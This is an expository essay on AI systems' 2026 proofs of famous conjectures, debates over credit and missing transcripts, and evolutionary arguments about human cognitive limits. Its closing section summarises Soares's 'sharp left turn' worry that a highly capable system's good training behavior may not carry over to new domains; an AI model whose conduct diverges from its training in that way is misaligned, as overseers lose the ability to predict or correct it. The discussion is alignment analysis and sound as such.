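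## New results from frontier systems

During 2026, AI systems found many correct solutions that no person had written down. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the first historically significant proof from an AI model came on May 20, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. By the end of November, AI systems had settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

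### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

Suppose a computer has to answer a yes-or-no question about a very long string of random bits while reading as few of the bits as possible. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that, for most strings, a quantum computer couldn't do this with far fewer readings than an ordinary one. They reduced the question to one about polynomials.

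These polynomials take $n$ bits and return a number between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is a measure of how much the result changes, on average, when that bit flips. The conjecture is that every polynomial $p$ of degree $d$ has some bit $i$ with

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i(p)\ \ge\ \mathrm{poly}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{d}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ measures how much the result varies between inputs, and "poly" means a fixed power, up to a constant factor. Since $n$ doesn't appear, even a polynomial with astronomically many inputs must have one that matters.

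*Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) explains how this answers the original question. If a quantum algorithm reads its input $T$ times, its chance of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most $2T$. An ordinary computer can find an influential bit of that polynomial, read it, substitute its value and repeat until the remaining polynomial is nearly constant. The new proof guarantees that a polynomial of degree $d$ has a bit with influence of at least roughly $1/d^6$. For a quantum algorithm that makes ten readings, $d$ is at most 20, so this is at least about one in 64 million, ignoring constant factors. Even an influence this small is enough to keep the number of readings the ordinary computer needs within a fixed power of $T$.

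David Turturean of the startup Physical Superintelligence chose to work on the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture and built a system that ran many instances of an unreleased Anthropic model. In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), Turturean writes that the instances searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones, combined and tested them, and supervised one another. The system found the proof on the third day of a run, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, then checked it. Aaronson doesn't know how much Turturean's system contributed and how much the model did.

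Human experts have also worked through the argument. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) divide it into four main steps and relate each to earlier work, such as a lemma by David Reimer. The proof is therefore closely connected to existing mathematics, but the people who knew that mathematics hadn't found it in 17 years. Some had focused all their research on the conjecture and proved only special cases.

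This means the result goes beyond what the field collectively knew in 2026. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture with some more years of work, so the result might not pass a stricter test that gives the experts decades to confer.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results at once. The one that Aaronson (2026) discusses most in *The Mathocalypse* is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

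A unique game is a puzzle in which every clue links two unknowns, and knowing either one determines the other. If all the clues can be true at once, a solution is easy to find, because you can try each value for one unknown and follow the clues from there. Finding a good solution is harder when some of the clues conflict. The unique games conjecture is that telling puzzles where nearly all the clues can be true at once from puzzles where hardly any can is NP-hard. (NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.) If the conjecture is true, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is also NP-hard for many optimization problems.

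The proof shows how to turn any logical formula of a standard type into such a puzzle. If we want a gap between 99% and 1%, for example, at least 99% of the clues can hold together when some choice of true and false satisfies the formula, and at most 1% can when no choice does. Anyone with a fast way to tell the puzzles apart could therefore quickly determine which formulas have solutions, which is known to be NP-hard.

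It is hard to find an encoding in which small random errors rarely change the value that an honest encoding gives but still disrupt attempts to cheat, because the two requirements conflict. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which searches OpenAI's release for new mathematical tools, describes the solution. The proof puts the values in a larger space and reads them with a nonlinear rule. The errors seldom change the result, but any large enough family of linear tests detects them at least one time in eight. An existing theorem by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra then applies unchanged.

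Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years, gave Aaronson her first impressions that night. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" rather than using either of the two codes specialists know. She also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and she had to ask OpenAI's model Astra to gather its main claims, which were scattered throughout. She still thought there might be a proof using a more natural code.

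Her judgment is compatible with the analysis in *What the Machine Invented*. The encoding was new, while the theorem that completes the argument came from the literature. The system did more than join two known facts, because it had to construct the missing piece between them. A Lean version of the proof, in 475 files, includes new formal proofs of several earlier theorems on which the proof depends.

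People seem to have done little of the work directly. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a report that most of the results in OpenAI's release came from a single prompt. But people had posed the conjecture and built most of the theory around it, and they were still making progress. Three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone of their own after hearing rumors of the AI proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026).

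### Algorithms that experts thought impossible

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. Simple methods take about $n^2$ steps. The standard method for a related problem, finding the shortest route between every pair of $n$ places, takes about $n^3$ steps. Many computer scientists assumed that no algorithm could lower either exponent, and used these assumptions to argue that other problems were hard too. In 2015, for example, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and two colleagues based new results on the conjecture that at least one of these two assumptions or a third one is true, which they called "extremely popular".

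Both assumptions turned out to be false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponent to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Vassilevska Williams explained in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which she and Alman simplified and strengthened.

The improvement has no practical use. If the step counts were exactly $n^2$ and $n^{1.9992}$, the new method would halve the work only when $n$ reached about $10^{376}$. But it shows that an exponent below 2 is possible, which undermines the many hardness results that assumed it was not.

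These results are especially informative about the limits on training because the experts' shared belief was wrong. A chess model can outperform weak players by taking something like a majority vote among them, but a majority vote among computer scientists would have supported both assumptions. OpenAI's October release includes a similar case. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently, given a suitable table of yes-or-no answers. The AI proof shows that it could, and Aaronson says most specialists expected the opposite.

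### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Let $\pi(x)$ be the number of primes up to $x$, and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ a standard estimate of it. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that for every $x$ of at least 2,657,

$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)|<\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\log x}{8\pi}$$

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. The estimate is off by about 38,000, and the hypothesis implies that the error is less than 1.1 million. Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros determine the errors in the estimate. Under the hypothesis, all of these zeros lie on one line, apart from a simple, well-understood family.

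AI systems approached the full result in stages. In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had drawn on decades of work by mathematicians to raise the proportion of these zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by October, AI had also proved that no such zero is more than 3/8 from the line. Human experts unpacked that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

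On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis and of a more general version. Alpöge gives an unusually detailed account of who did what. He supplied the plan to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. Claude then did much of the work in areas that Alpöge says he hasn't mastered. Claude's timeline begins on October 6, about six weeks before the announcement.

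Part of the plan came from Sergei Stepanov's proof of a similar statement with polynomials in place of whole numbers. His method bounds the number of solutions of an equation by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a tenfold zero, there can be at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

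The new proof uses a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, to imitate repetition. Alpöge says that Claude proposed a chain of length $\sqrt{X}$ for a sum over the numbers up to $X$, so a sum up to a million would use a thousand lifts. He expects this detail alone to astonish other mathematicians.

The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. Alpöge also had a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but he considered it unreadable and didn't release it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code compiled and that its final theorem was the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already put into Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof.

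People have been slower to understand the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems. It still leaves 13 steps unproved and relies on the Lean code for parts of the argument. By November 25, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

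The result goes beyond what the field had achieved in 167 years. It is weaker evidence about what a model can do alone, because Alpöge had prepared for this problem since he was a student. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people could know all of that in detail, so Claude's advantage may have come partly from its breadth of knowledge.

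### New ideas or new combinations

In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026) jokes that AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, whereas most mathematicians have new ideas and write them up well. His point is fair, because if a proof counts as recombination whenever most of its parts are in the literature, most human proofs do too.

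Specialists still see differences between the AI results. The May disproof of Erdős's conjecture used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, an approach Quanta Magazine considers innovative. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. The encoding in the Unique Games proof seems to be a new object. The Riemann proof adapts a known strategy to a setting where a central part of that strategy had no counterpart.

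First impressions of novelty can also be misleading. The Komlós conjecture is that, given any number of vectors of length at most 1, one can always choose a plus or minus sign for each so that every coordinate of their sum stays below a fixed constant in absolute value. An AI research agent proved this with a constant of about 7.5, using many advanced techniques. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) explains that much of this was unnecessary for anyone who didn't need the best constant, and presents a later, much more elementary proof. A reader of the first proof might have credited its success to the advanced techniques. The ideas that seem to matter in the Riemann proof may likewise change once people have simplified it.

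The systems added computation, including the choice of what to try, but none of these proofs adds information, in Shannon's sense, to the axioms.

### Who contributed the ideas

*The Refutability Gap* (2026) points to three gaps in the evidence for claims that frontier systems have produced new results. Outsiders can't search the training data for earlier versions of an idea, they often lack transcripts of the work, and companies don't report their failures.

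Anthropic released a record of one agent's work on its August result on the zeta function, with notes that Claude wrote afterwards. The record includes the agent's files and messages but not the model's private reasoning, which may be the most important part. A reader can therefore see when an idea appeared in a file, but not necessarily how the model reached it.

The number of successes is hard to interpret without the number of failures. OpenAI's 372 results would be more impressive if the company had tried 500 problems than if it had tried 50,000. Aaronson was surprised that the release didn't include the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, and assumed that OpenAI must have tried it. This objection has less force for the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody can say that Anthropic chose that problem afterwards because it had turned out to be easy. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge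 Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), points out that people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

A dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, shows why transcripts matter. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had taken 88 hours to prove that a smoothly moving fluid can break down in a finite time. The proof adds an outside force that pushes the fluid. As Quanta Magazine explains, mathematicians had earlier used irregular forces to make fluids behave abnormally, but the official version of the problem requires a smooth force.

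The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the same route with Alpöge, building on research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster argued that a model given only the statement of the problem wouldn't find this route within a few days. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all allegations about the proof's origins.

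Even if nobody gave the model private information, it could have learned the route from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work. The model would then deserve credit for completing the proof but much less for choosing the direction. A complete record of the prompts and the model's reasoning might show whether this happened, which can't be determined from the finished proof.

The other dispute concerns biology. In September, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*,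 October 2026).

In The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), Anthropic replied that it didn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't read them. Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had a larger role in guiding the search than the company suggested.

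A match between two findings is weak evidence of copying when both teams can search the same public databases. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different, a problem related to whether P equals NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the two proofs give different lower bounds, which suggests that at least part of the work was separate. But independent discovery wouldn't answer Mestre's question about how much people directed Claude. Claude would have shown much less initiative if people had narrowed its search to one promising family of enzymes than if it had started with the whole database.

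### Results that a proof checker can't assess

Lean checks whether a theorem follows from the axioms, provided that someone has stated the theorem correctly. It doesn't check any explanation that comes with the proof. According to Torres, a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen shows that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written proof. The formal result can stand even if the written proof has gaps, but a mathematician who reads the written proof to judge how original the ideas are may be judging an argument that Lean didn't check.

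AI-written mathematics is less reliable when a formal checker hasn't examined it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a program called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own reviewers had missed, but the main conclusions still held after correction. In another case, a manuscript passed three AI reviews after a repair, and OSVerify then found an error that invalidated the proof.

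Some of what people want from mathematics has no checker. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede define a proof as something that people can share and that gives them understanding, and they deny that the AI proofs qualify. Their definition is too strict for deciding whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, which the Lean proof has settled. But these results don't demonstrate the skill their definition requires, which is writing proofs that people can share and understand. Claude's 250,000-page write-up was useless even to the mathematician who had worked on it.

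Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test. If he is right, AI should succeed sooner in areas such as software and chip design, where tests are quick, than in areas where a test takes months or depends on judgment. Evidence outside mathematics is scarcer and more mixed. Two models failed to match a recent human training method even though they could run experiments. The agents found the candidate CRISPR-like system in the databases in less than a day, but its function was still unknown in early October, and biologists can establish it only in the laboratory.

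## Human abilities and limits in the light of evolution

People proved theorems for more than two thousand years before any AI system did, using brains that had evolved among hunter-gatherers. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, didn't think natural selection could explain this ability. He argued in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870) that people had much better brains than their ancestors could have used.

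### Wallace's puzzle

Natural selection preserves a change only if it helps its owner survive and reproduce. Wallace inferred that selection could make a species slightly better than its competitors but could never prepare it for the future. Yet Stone Age skulls were about as large as modern ones, and he considered brain size one of the most important measures of mental power. He concluded that people had brains close to a philosopher's long before philosophy existed, although a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for the lives they led.

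He was particularly puzzled by the abstract ideas of "form and number" behind geometry and arithmetic, since he couldn't see how they had ever helped anyone find food. He concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution for its own purposes, much as farmers had bred the Guernsey cow for milk.

Much of Wallace's evidence was Victorian prejudice. He ranked living peoples from "savage" to "civilised" and claimed that those he called savage needed hardly more intelligence than wolves. But hunter-gatherers have to interpret tracks, know large numbers of plants and animals, make complicated tools and manage alliances. Brain size is also a poor guide to ability. In a 2015 review by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues, brain size accounted for only about 6% of the variation in people's intelligence test scores.

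But the dates are still puzzling. Humans had brains of roughly modern size about 300,000 years ago, although brain shape kept changing for much longer. Writing is little more than 5,000 years old, and algebra is younger still, so selection can't have shaped the brain for algebra before anyone did it.

### Uses that selection never favored

Within the year, the philosopher Chauncey Wright replied to Wallace in *Limits of Natural Selection*. He suggested that the surplus abilities might be incidental to useful ones. He thought that even a slight command of language might take more brainpower than the greatest skill at anything else. In that case, people who only needed to talk to one another already had brains that could do much more.

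A broader version of this answer is that selection favored learning in general. A group that moves between forests and grasslands, or lives through a change of climate, can't rely on a fixed set of skills. A learning ability flexible enough for new plants, tools and alliances might also be enough for geometry. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why nearly all children learn to speak without lessons yet need years of school to learn reading and algebra.

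Gould and Vrba (1982) coined the term "exaptation" for a trait that evolved for one use, or for none, and now serves another. Feathers, for example, probably kept the ancestors of birds warm before they helped any of them fly. Gould and Vrba pointed out that biologists had used "adaptation" both for features that selection had shaped for their present role and for any feature that is useful now. They thought that most of what the human brain now does is the result of exaptation.

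Gould and Vrba found biologists' existing term, "preadaptation", misleading because it suggested that the later use was planned (Pievani and Serrelli, 2011). Wallace made this mistake when he described the brain as "prepared in advance". But calling mathematics an exaptation doesn't explain much unless someone can identify the older ability it uses.

### What reading does to the brain

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen gave a more specific account, which they call neuronal recycling. In lecture slides from the Collège de France, Dehaene describes the architecture of the primate brain as tightly limited and genetically controlled, with some room for change. A new cultural skill therefore has to take over circuits that already do something similar. Reading, for example, would use circuits that evolved for recognizing objects.

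Brain imaging supports this. When people read, a small region on the underside of the left hemisphere becomes active, in nearly the same place in all good readers, whatever writing system they use. The region begins to respond to a script as a person learns to read it. Cognition and Culture's *In praise of neuroscience (for once)* describes an epilepsy patient who lost the ability to read after surgeons removed this region. This is much stronger evidence than a scan, because a region can be active during a task without being necessary for it.

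The older function also seems to affect reading. Treating mirror images as the same object helps an animal recognize a predator whether it is facing left or right. But "b" and "d" are also mirror images, and young children often confuse them. People who have learned to read are better at telling mirror images apart than people who haven't.

Written numbers have their own brain region. Hannagan (2015) reviews evidence that the number and reading regions are in consistent places across people, fonts, and even senses. The consistency across senses means that the reading region isn't purely visual. Its position may depend as much on its connections to language areas as on its earlier role in processing objects. In either case, the brain had a suitable place for reading before anyone could read.

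### Skills that build up over generations

If the circuits were there all along, it is harder to see why mathematics took so long to appear. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes the delay to cumulative culture, in which each generation learns what earlier ones worked out and adds a little. He, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson credit human success mainly to learning from others rather than to innate intelligence, and *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014) takes the same view.

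Henrich's examples include the lost European explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in 1861 in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. The explorers had been eating nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha also ate, but they hadn't copied the whole method of preparing it and were probably poisoned. Living there required more knowledge than two intelligent men could work out before they starved, which is nearly the opposite of Wallace's belief that such a life required little intelligence.

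In 2004 Henrich published a model of how skills can improve while brains stay the same. In each generation, $N$ learners try to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or insight. The average skill then changes by

$$\Delta\bar z=-\alpha+\beta\,(0.577+\ln N)$$

per generation, where $\alpha$ measures how much skill a typical copy loses and $\beta$ how widely the copies vary. If $\alpha$ is five times $\beta$, skill improves in any group of more than about 83 learners. For a harder skill, where $\alpha$ is eight times $\beta$, the group needs about 1,700. Archaeologists dispute how well population size explains the actual history of tools. The model does show, however, that a society can become much more capable without any change in its members' brains.

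Neuronal recycling explains how a brain can read or do arithmetic at all, and culture explains why people began so late. The evidence for recycling is best for reading, because researchers can compare people who can read with people who never learned. Nobody has traced advanced mathematics to older circuits in the same detail.

### Memory, energy, size and speed

The human brain also has measurable limits. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that people can repeat back about seven unfamiliar items after seeing or hearing them once. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the true capacity of working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, is about four items. People do better on many tests because they rehearse the items or group them. For example, someone who knows the abbreviations FBI, CIA and USA can remember the letters FBICIAUSA as three items instead of nine.

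To multiply 347 by 285 in your head, you have to remember the partial products 1,735, 27,760 and 69,400 and then add them. On paper, you only need to handle a couple of digits at a time because the rest is written down. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why working memory is limited to four items, such as interference between items, but they have not shown that natural selection favored the limit. Of the limits discussed here, this one therefore has the weakest link to evolutionary history.

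Energy is a clearer constraint. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, or somewhat less than 20 watts. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that nerve signals use so much energy that perhaps fewer than 1% of the neurons in the cortex can be highly active at once. A larger brain would have needed more energy, a serious disadvantage for an animal that often went hungry.

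How human ancestors got enough energy for larger brains is less certain. Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler suggested in 1995 that these ancestors evolved smaller guts, which also use a lot of energy. But when Ana Navarrete and colleagues compared 100 mammal species in 2011, they found no general tendency for species with larger brains to have smaller guts. Human ancestors may still have saved energy this way, or they may have eaten better food or used less energy to move around.

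An adult human brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimeters, more than three times a chimpanzee's. In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn proposed that walking upright had kept the pelvis narrow, so babies had to be born before their heads grew too large. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued in 2012 that birth instead comes when the mother can no longer meet the baby's growing energy needs. Either way, the pelvis can't set a strict limit on adult brain size, because a newborn's brain is just under 30% of its adult size.

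The speed of nerve signals has the firmest evolutionary explanation. Neurons in all animals with nervous systems work by moving charged atoms across a membrane, and selection has only been able to modify this inherited mechanism. Thin fibers carry signals at about one meter per second, and the fastest insulated ones at about 100. In an uninsulated fiber, speed grows with the square root of the diameter, so doubling the speed takes four times the diameter and, for the same length, 16 times the volume. Insulation lets a much thinner fiber reach the same speed, but it also takes up space. A brain therefore can't make all its connections fast without becoming larger, which increases the distances that signals have to travel.

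None of these figures shows that there is any truth people can't discover. A slow thinker with little memory can take longer and write things down. Several philosophers have argued for a limit that more time wouldn't remove.

### The case for blind spots

The philosopher Colin McGinn calls this limit cognitive closure. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he defines a type of mind as closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the idea of an electron. Electrons exist all the same, so a thing can be natural and still be beyond a particular kind of mind. McGinn sees no reason to think that human minds are free of such limits.

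Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, reached a similar conclusion from the nature of minds in general. A thing with no built-in structure, such as a brick, doesn't learn or believe anything. Any mind must therefore have some structure, and that structure will restrict which beliefs the mind can have. Fodor inferred that there are probably some truths it can't believe, though he didn't claim to know which.

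The linguist Noam Chomsky sees limits on human abilities as ordinary biology. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he says that the genes that let us grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings. Rats never learn to run a maze whose turns follow the prime numbers, however long they train, because they lack the concept. He divides questions into problems, which humans could in principle solve, and mysteries, which they can't. A mystery to humans might be simple for a creature with a different kind of mind.

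McGinn goes further and calls the way the brain produces consciousness a mystery. We can examine our own experience by introspection, but not how it depends on the brain. He also argues that a complete theory of consciousness would have to include what it is like to be a bat, which we can't know because we don't sense the world by echoes. This argument assumes that explaining an experience requires being able to imagine it. A theory might correctly explain how a bat's brain produces its experience without giving anyone that experience.

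Fodor shares McGinn's pessimism, but in *Too hard for our kind of mind*, in the London Review of Books, he leaves open whether consciousness is permanently beyond us, because one good idea has sometimes solved a problem that seemed hopeless. In an example from Chomsky, Bertrand Russell observed in 1927 that physics couldn't yet account for the laws of chemistry. Soon afterwards, quantum theory changed physics so that it could. A long record of failure is therefore weak evidence that a problem is permanently beyond human minds.

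### Does a constraint have to hide something?

Michael Vlerick accepts that evolution constrains the mind but argues that this doesn't imply that some truths are out of reach. He distinguishes a representation from the thing it represents. One creature might locate points with numerical coordinates, and another by dividing a map into ever smaller squares. Each may be unable to use the other's method, but both can find the same point to the same precision. Similarly, a bat and a frog can both locate a fly, the bat by sound and the frog by sight.

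This refutes the claim that every constraint must hide something, but some constraints do. A creature that could only name whole-number coordinates would never find the points in between, no matter how long it searched. Knowing that the human mind has a structure isn't enough to tell whether it is more like this creature or the one with the squares.

An experiment on language shows what a harmless constraint might look like. The MIT Press Reader's *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension* discusses Moro's research on "impossible languages". In a 2003 study, he and his colleagues taught German speakers some rules from real foreign languages and some that no human language uses, such as putting the word for "no" after the third word of every sentence. People learned both kinds, but activity in Broca's area, a region important for language, increased only as they improved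 on the real rules. Evolution seems to have restricted what this region does, and people got around the restriction by learning the invented rules in another way.

In a sense, every finite mind is closed to some truths, whether or not it evolved. There are more real numbers than finite descriptions, so no language can describe each of them. This limit would apply equally to a mind designed for science. People who argue for closure on evolutionary grounds therefore need to identify a truth that humans miss because of their particular history.

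They can reasonably say that such truths are likely. Every other species seems to have blind spots, and there was no selection pressure to rid humans of all of them. In 1881 Darwin wrote of his "horrid doubt" about whether convictions that had developed from the minds of lower animals could be trusted. But unlike other species, humans build tools for thinking.

### Minds with tools

The philosopher Daniel Dennett considers this a decisive omission. In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), a review of McGinn's book on consciousness, he agrees that an unaided brain probably couldn't grasp long division, let alone calculus. But people have paper, blackboards and, above all, language. Vlerick makes the same point about flight. McGinn had given human flight as an example of something that "shouldn't even be attempted", and Vlerick replies that people fly in airplanes.

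Tools can also reveal things that nobody was looking for. In 1896 Henri Becquerel found that uranium had darkened a photographic plate wrapped in black paper. No human sense detects radioactivity, and no one had the concept yet, but the darkened plate gave physicists an effect to explain.

Vlerick argues that tools change how people think as well as how much they can process. This is his answer to the objection that tools only add power, and so can't supply the new kind of idea that a blind spot requires. Immanuel Kant held that the human mind could only conceive of space and time as independent and absolute, but Albert Einstein used mathematics to replace them with a single spacetime. Nobody can know which tools people will invent, so Vlerick can't show that some tool exists for every problem. He claims only that his opponents haven't ruled it out.

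Dennett also questions the comparison with monkeys. A monkey doesn't understand what an electron is, but it isn't puzzled by electrons either. Humans do understand questions about consciousness, and Dennett asks for an example of a creature that understands a question but could never understand the answer. McGinn's best candidate is an imaginary mind that can only form ideas of things it has perceived. It might notice that solid objects need explaining, but it could never think of atoms. The example is coherent, so closure of this kind is possible, but it isn't evidence that any real creature has this limit.

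Dennett's other argument is weaker. Fodor and Chomsky hold that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences, so Dennett asks why these wouldn't include the ones that explain consciousness. Chomsky, replying to somebody else, argues that an infinite set can still have limits. There are infinitely many integers, for example, but they don't include the fractions.

Chomsky was replying to the physicist David Deutsch, who makes the most ambitious claim on the other side. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* summarizes his view that humans can explain anything that can be explained. The claim draws on the fact that a universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and paper can follow the same steps, so no alien could perform a computation that humans in principle could not. This is a better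 argument than an appeal to infinity because it is about which computations are possible, not just how many.

Being able to carry out the steps of any computation doesn't establish that people can understand everything. Someone who carried out one step per second for 80 years, without sleeping, would complete about 2.5 billion steps, which a phone can do in seconds. People can also follow steps without understanding them. One critic of Deutsch's view says that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic without any idea why he was doing it.

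On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer asked Deutsch about adults who fail at apparently simple tasks. Deutsch replied that when about a quarter of the population can't do something, the cause must be their "software", meaning what they have learned, not their "hardware". This doesn't follow, because a hardware limit can be common. Almost everyone, for example, has a small working memory.

### Quantum mechanics as a test

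Quantum mechanics is a useful test because people can calculate with it but can't picture what it describes. Suppose a particle of light can reach a detector by two routes. The theory gives each route a number called an amplitude, and the chance of detection is the square of their sum. In one common arrangement, the amplitudes are $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. If you block either route, the chance is

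$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^2=\tfrac14$$

but if you leave both open, it is

$$\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac12\right)^2=0$$

so opening another route to the detector stops the light from reaching it. If each particle simply took one route or the other, opening the second route could only increase the chance. The arithmetic is easy, and experiments confirm it, but nobody has a satisfying mental image of a single particle that somehow depends on both routes.

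In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) use cases like this to separate two meanings of "understand". A person understands a theory psychologically if it makes intuitive sense to them, and understands the world through the theory if it is accurate and coherent. Either can occur without the other. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Sun goes around the Earth, makes intuitive sense but is false. Quantum mechanics may never make intuitive sense, but physicists can use it to describe particles accurately. Vlerick and Boudry argue that the bewilderment about consciousness McGinn cites as evidence shows only that the answer would be hard to grasp intuitively, not that nobody could find it.

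The success of quantum mechanics refutes one version of the evolutionary argument. Our intuitions about objects developed among rocks, animals and tools, and they fail for particles, but people still found a theory that works. This doesn't refute McGinn's whole position, because he says in a footnote that the more arcane parts of quantum theory may be just within human reach. He claims that a theory of consciousness needs a concept people can't form, whereas quantum mechanics needed only concepts that mathematicians could define.

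Chomsky draws nearly the opposite lesson from a similar case. Newton considered it absurd that gravity should act at a distance. Chomsky thinks that scientists never overcame this difficulty, but stopped trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it. By that standard, physics had reached a human limit more than two centuries before quantum mechanics.

The two sides agree on nearly all the facts but disagree about what counts as understanding. Vlerick and Boudry's standard is better for judging which truths people can discover and use, because a theory can guide experiments and machines even if no one can picture it. Chomsky's standard matters more to someone who wants to know why the world is as it is. Physicists, for example, still disagree about what happens between measurements in quantum mechanics.

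Quantum mechanics is also a favorable test, because people did find it. They found it because hot bodies and atoms gave off light in ways that older physics couldn't explain, so they knew something was missing. If some truths are as far beyond humans as electrons are beyond monkeys, people may never notice anything that needs explaining.

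## How far the comparison between evolution and AI training holds

Writers on AI often use human evolution as evidence of what training can do. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants, yet humans have built spacecraft, which none of their ancestors had to do in order to reproduce. If selection for reproduction could lead to that ability, training a network to predict text or win games might also produce abilities that nobody trained it for. Wallace thought such surplus abilities needed a guiding intelligence to explain them, but these writers treat them as a precedent for AI.

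### Soares's "sharp left turn"

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares adds a claim about speed. He expects some team eventually to train a system that works well so far outside its training distribution that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology. It probably won't need training on its most impressive feats, just as nobody had to breed rocket engineers for many generations before the Moon landing. Soares calls this the "sharp left turn". (His main worry is that the system's good behavior in training won't carry over to these new fields.)

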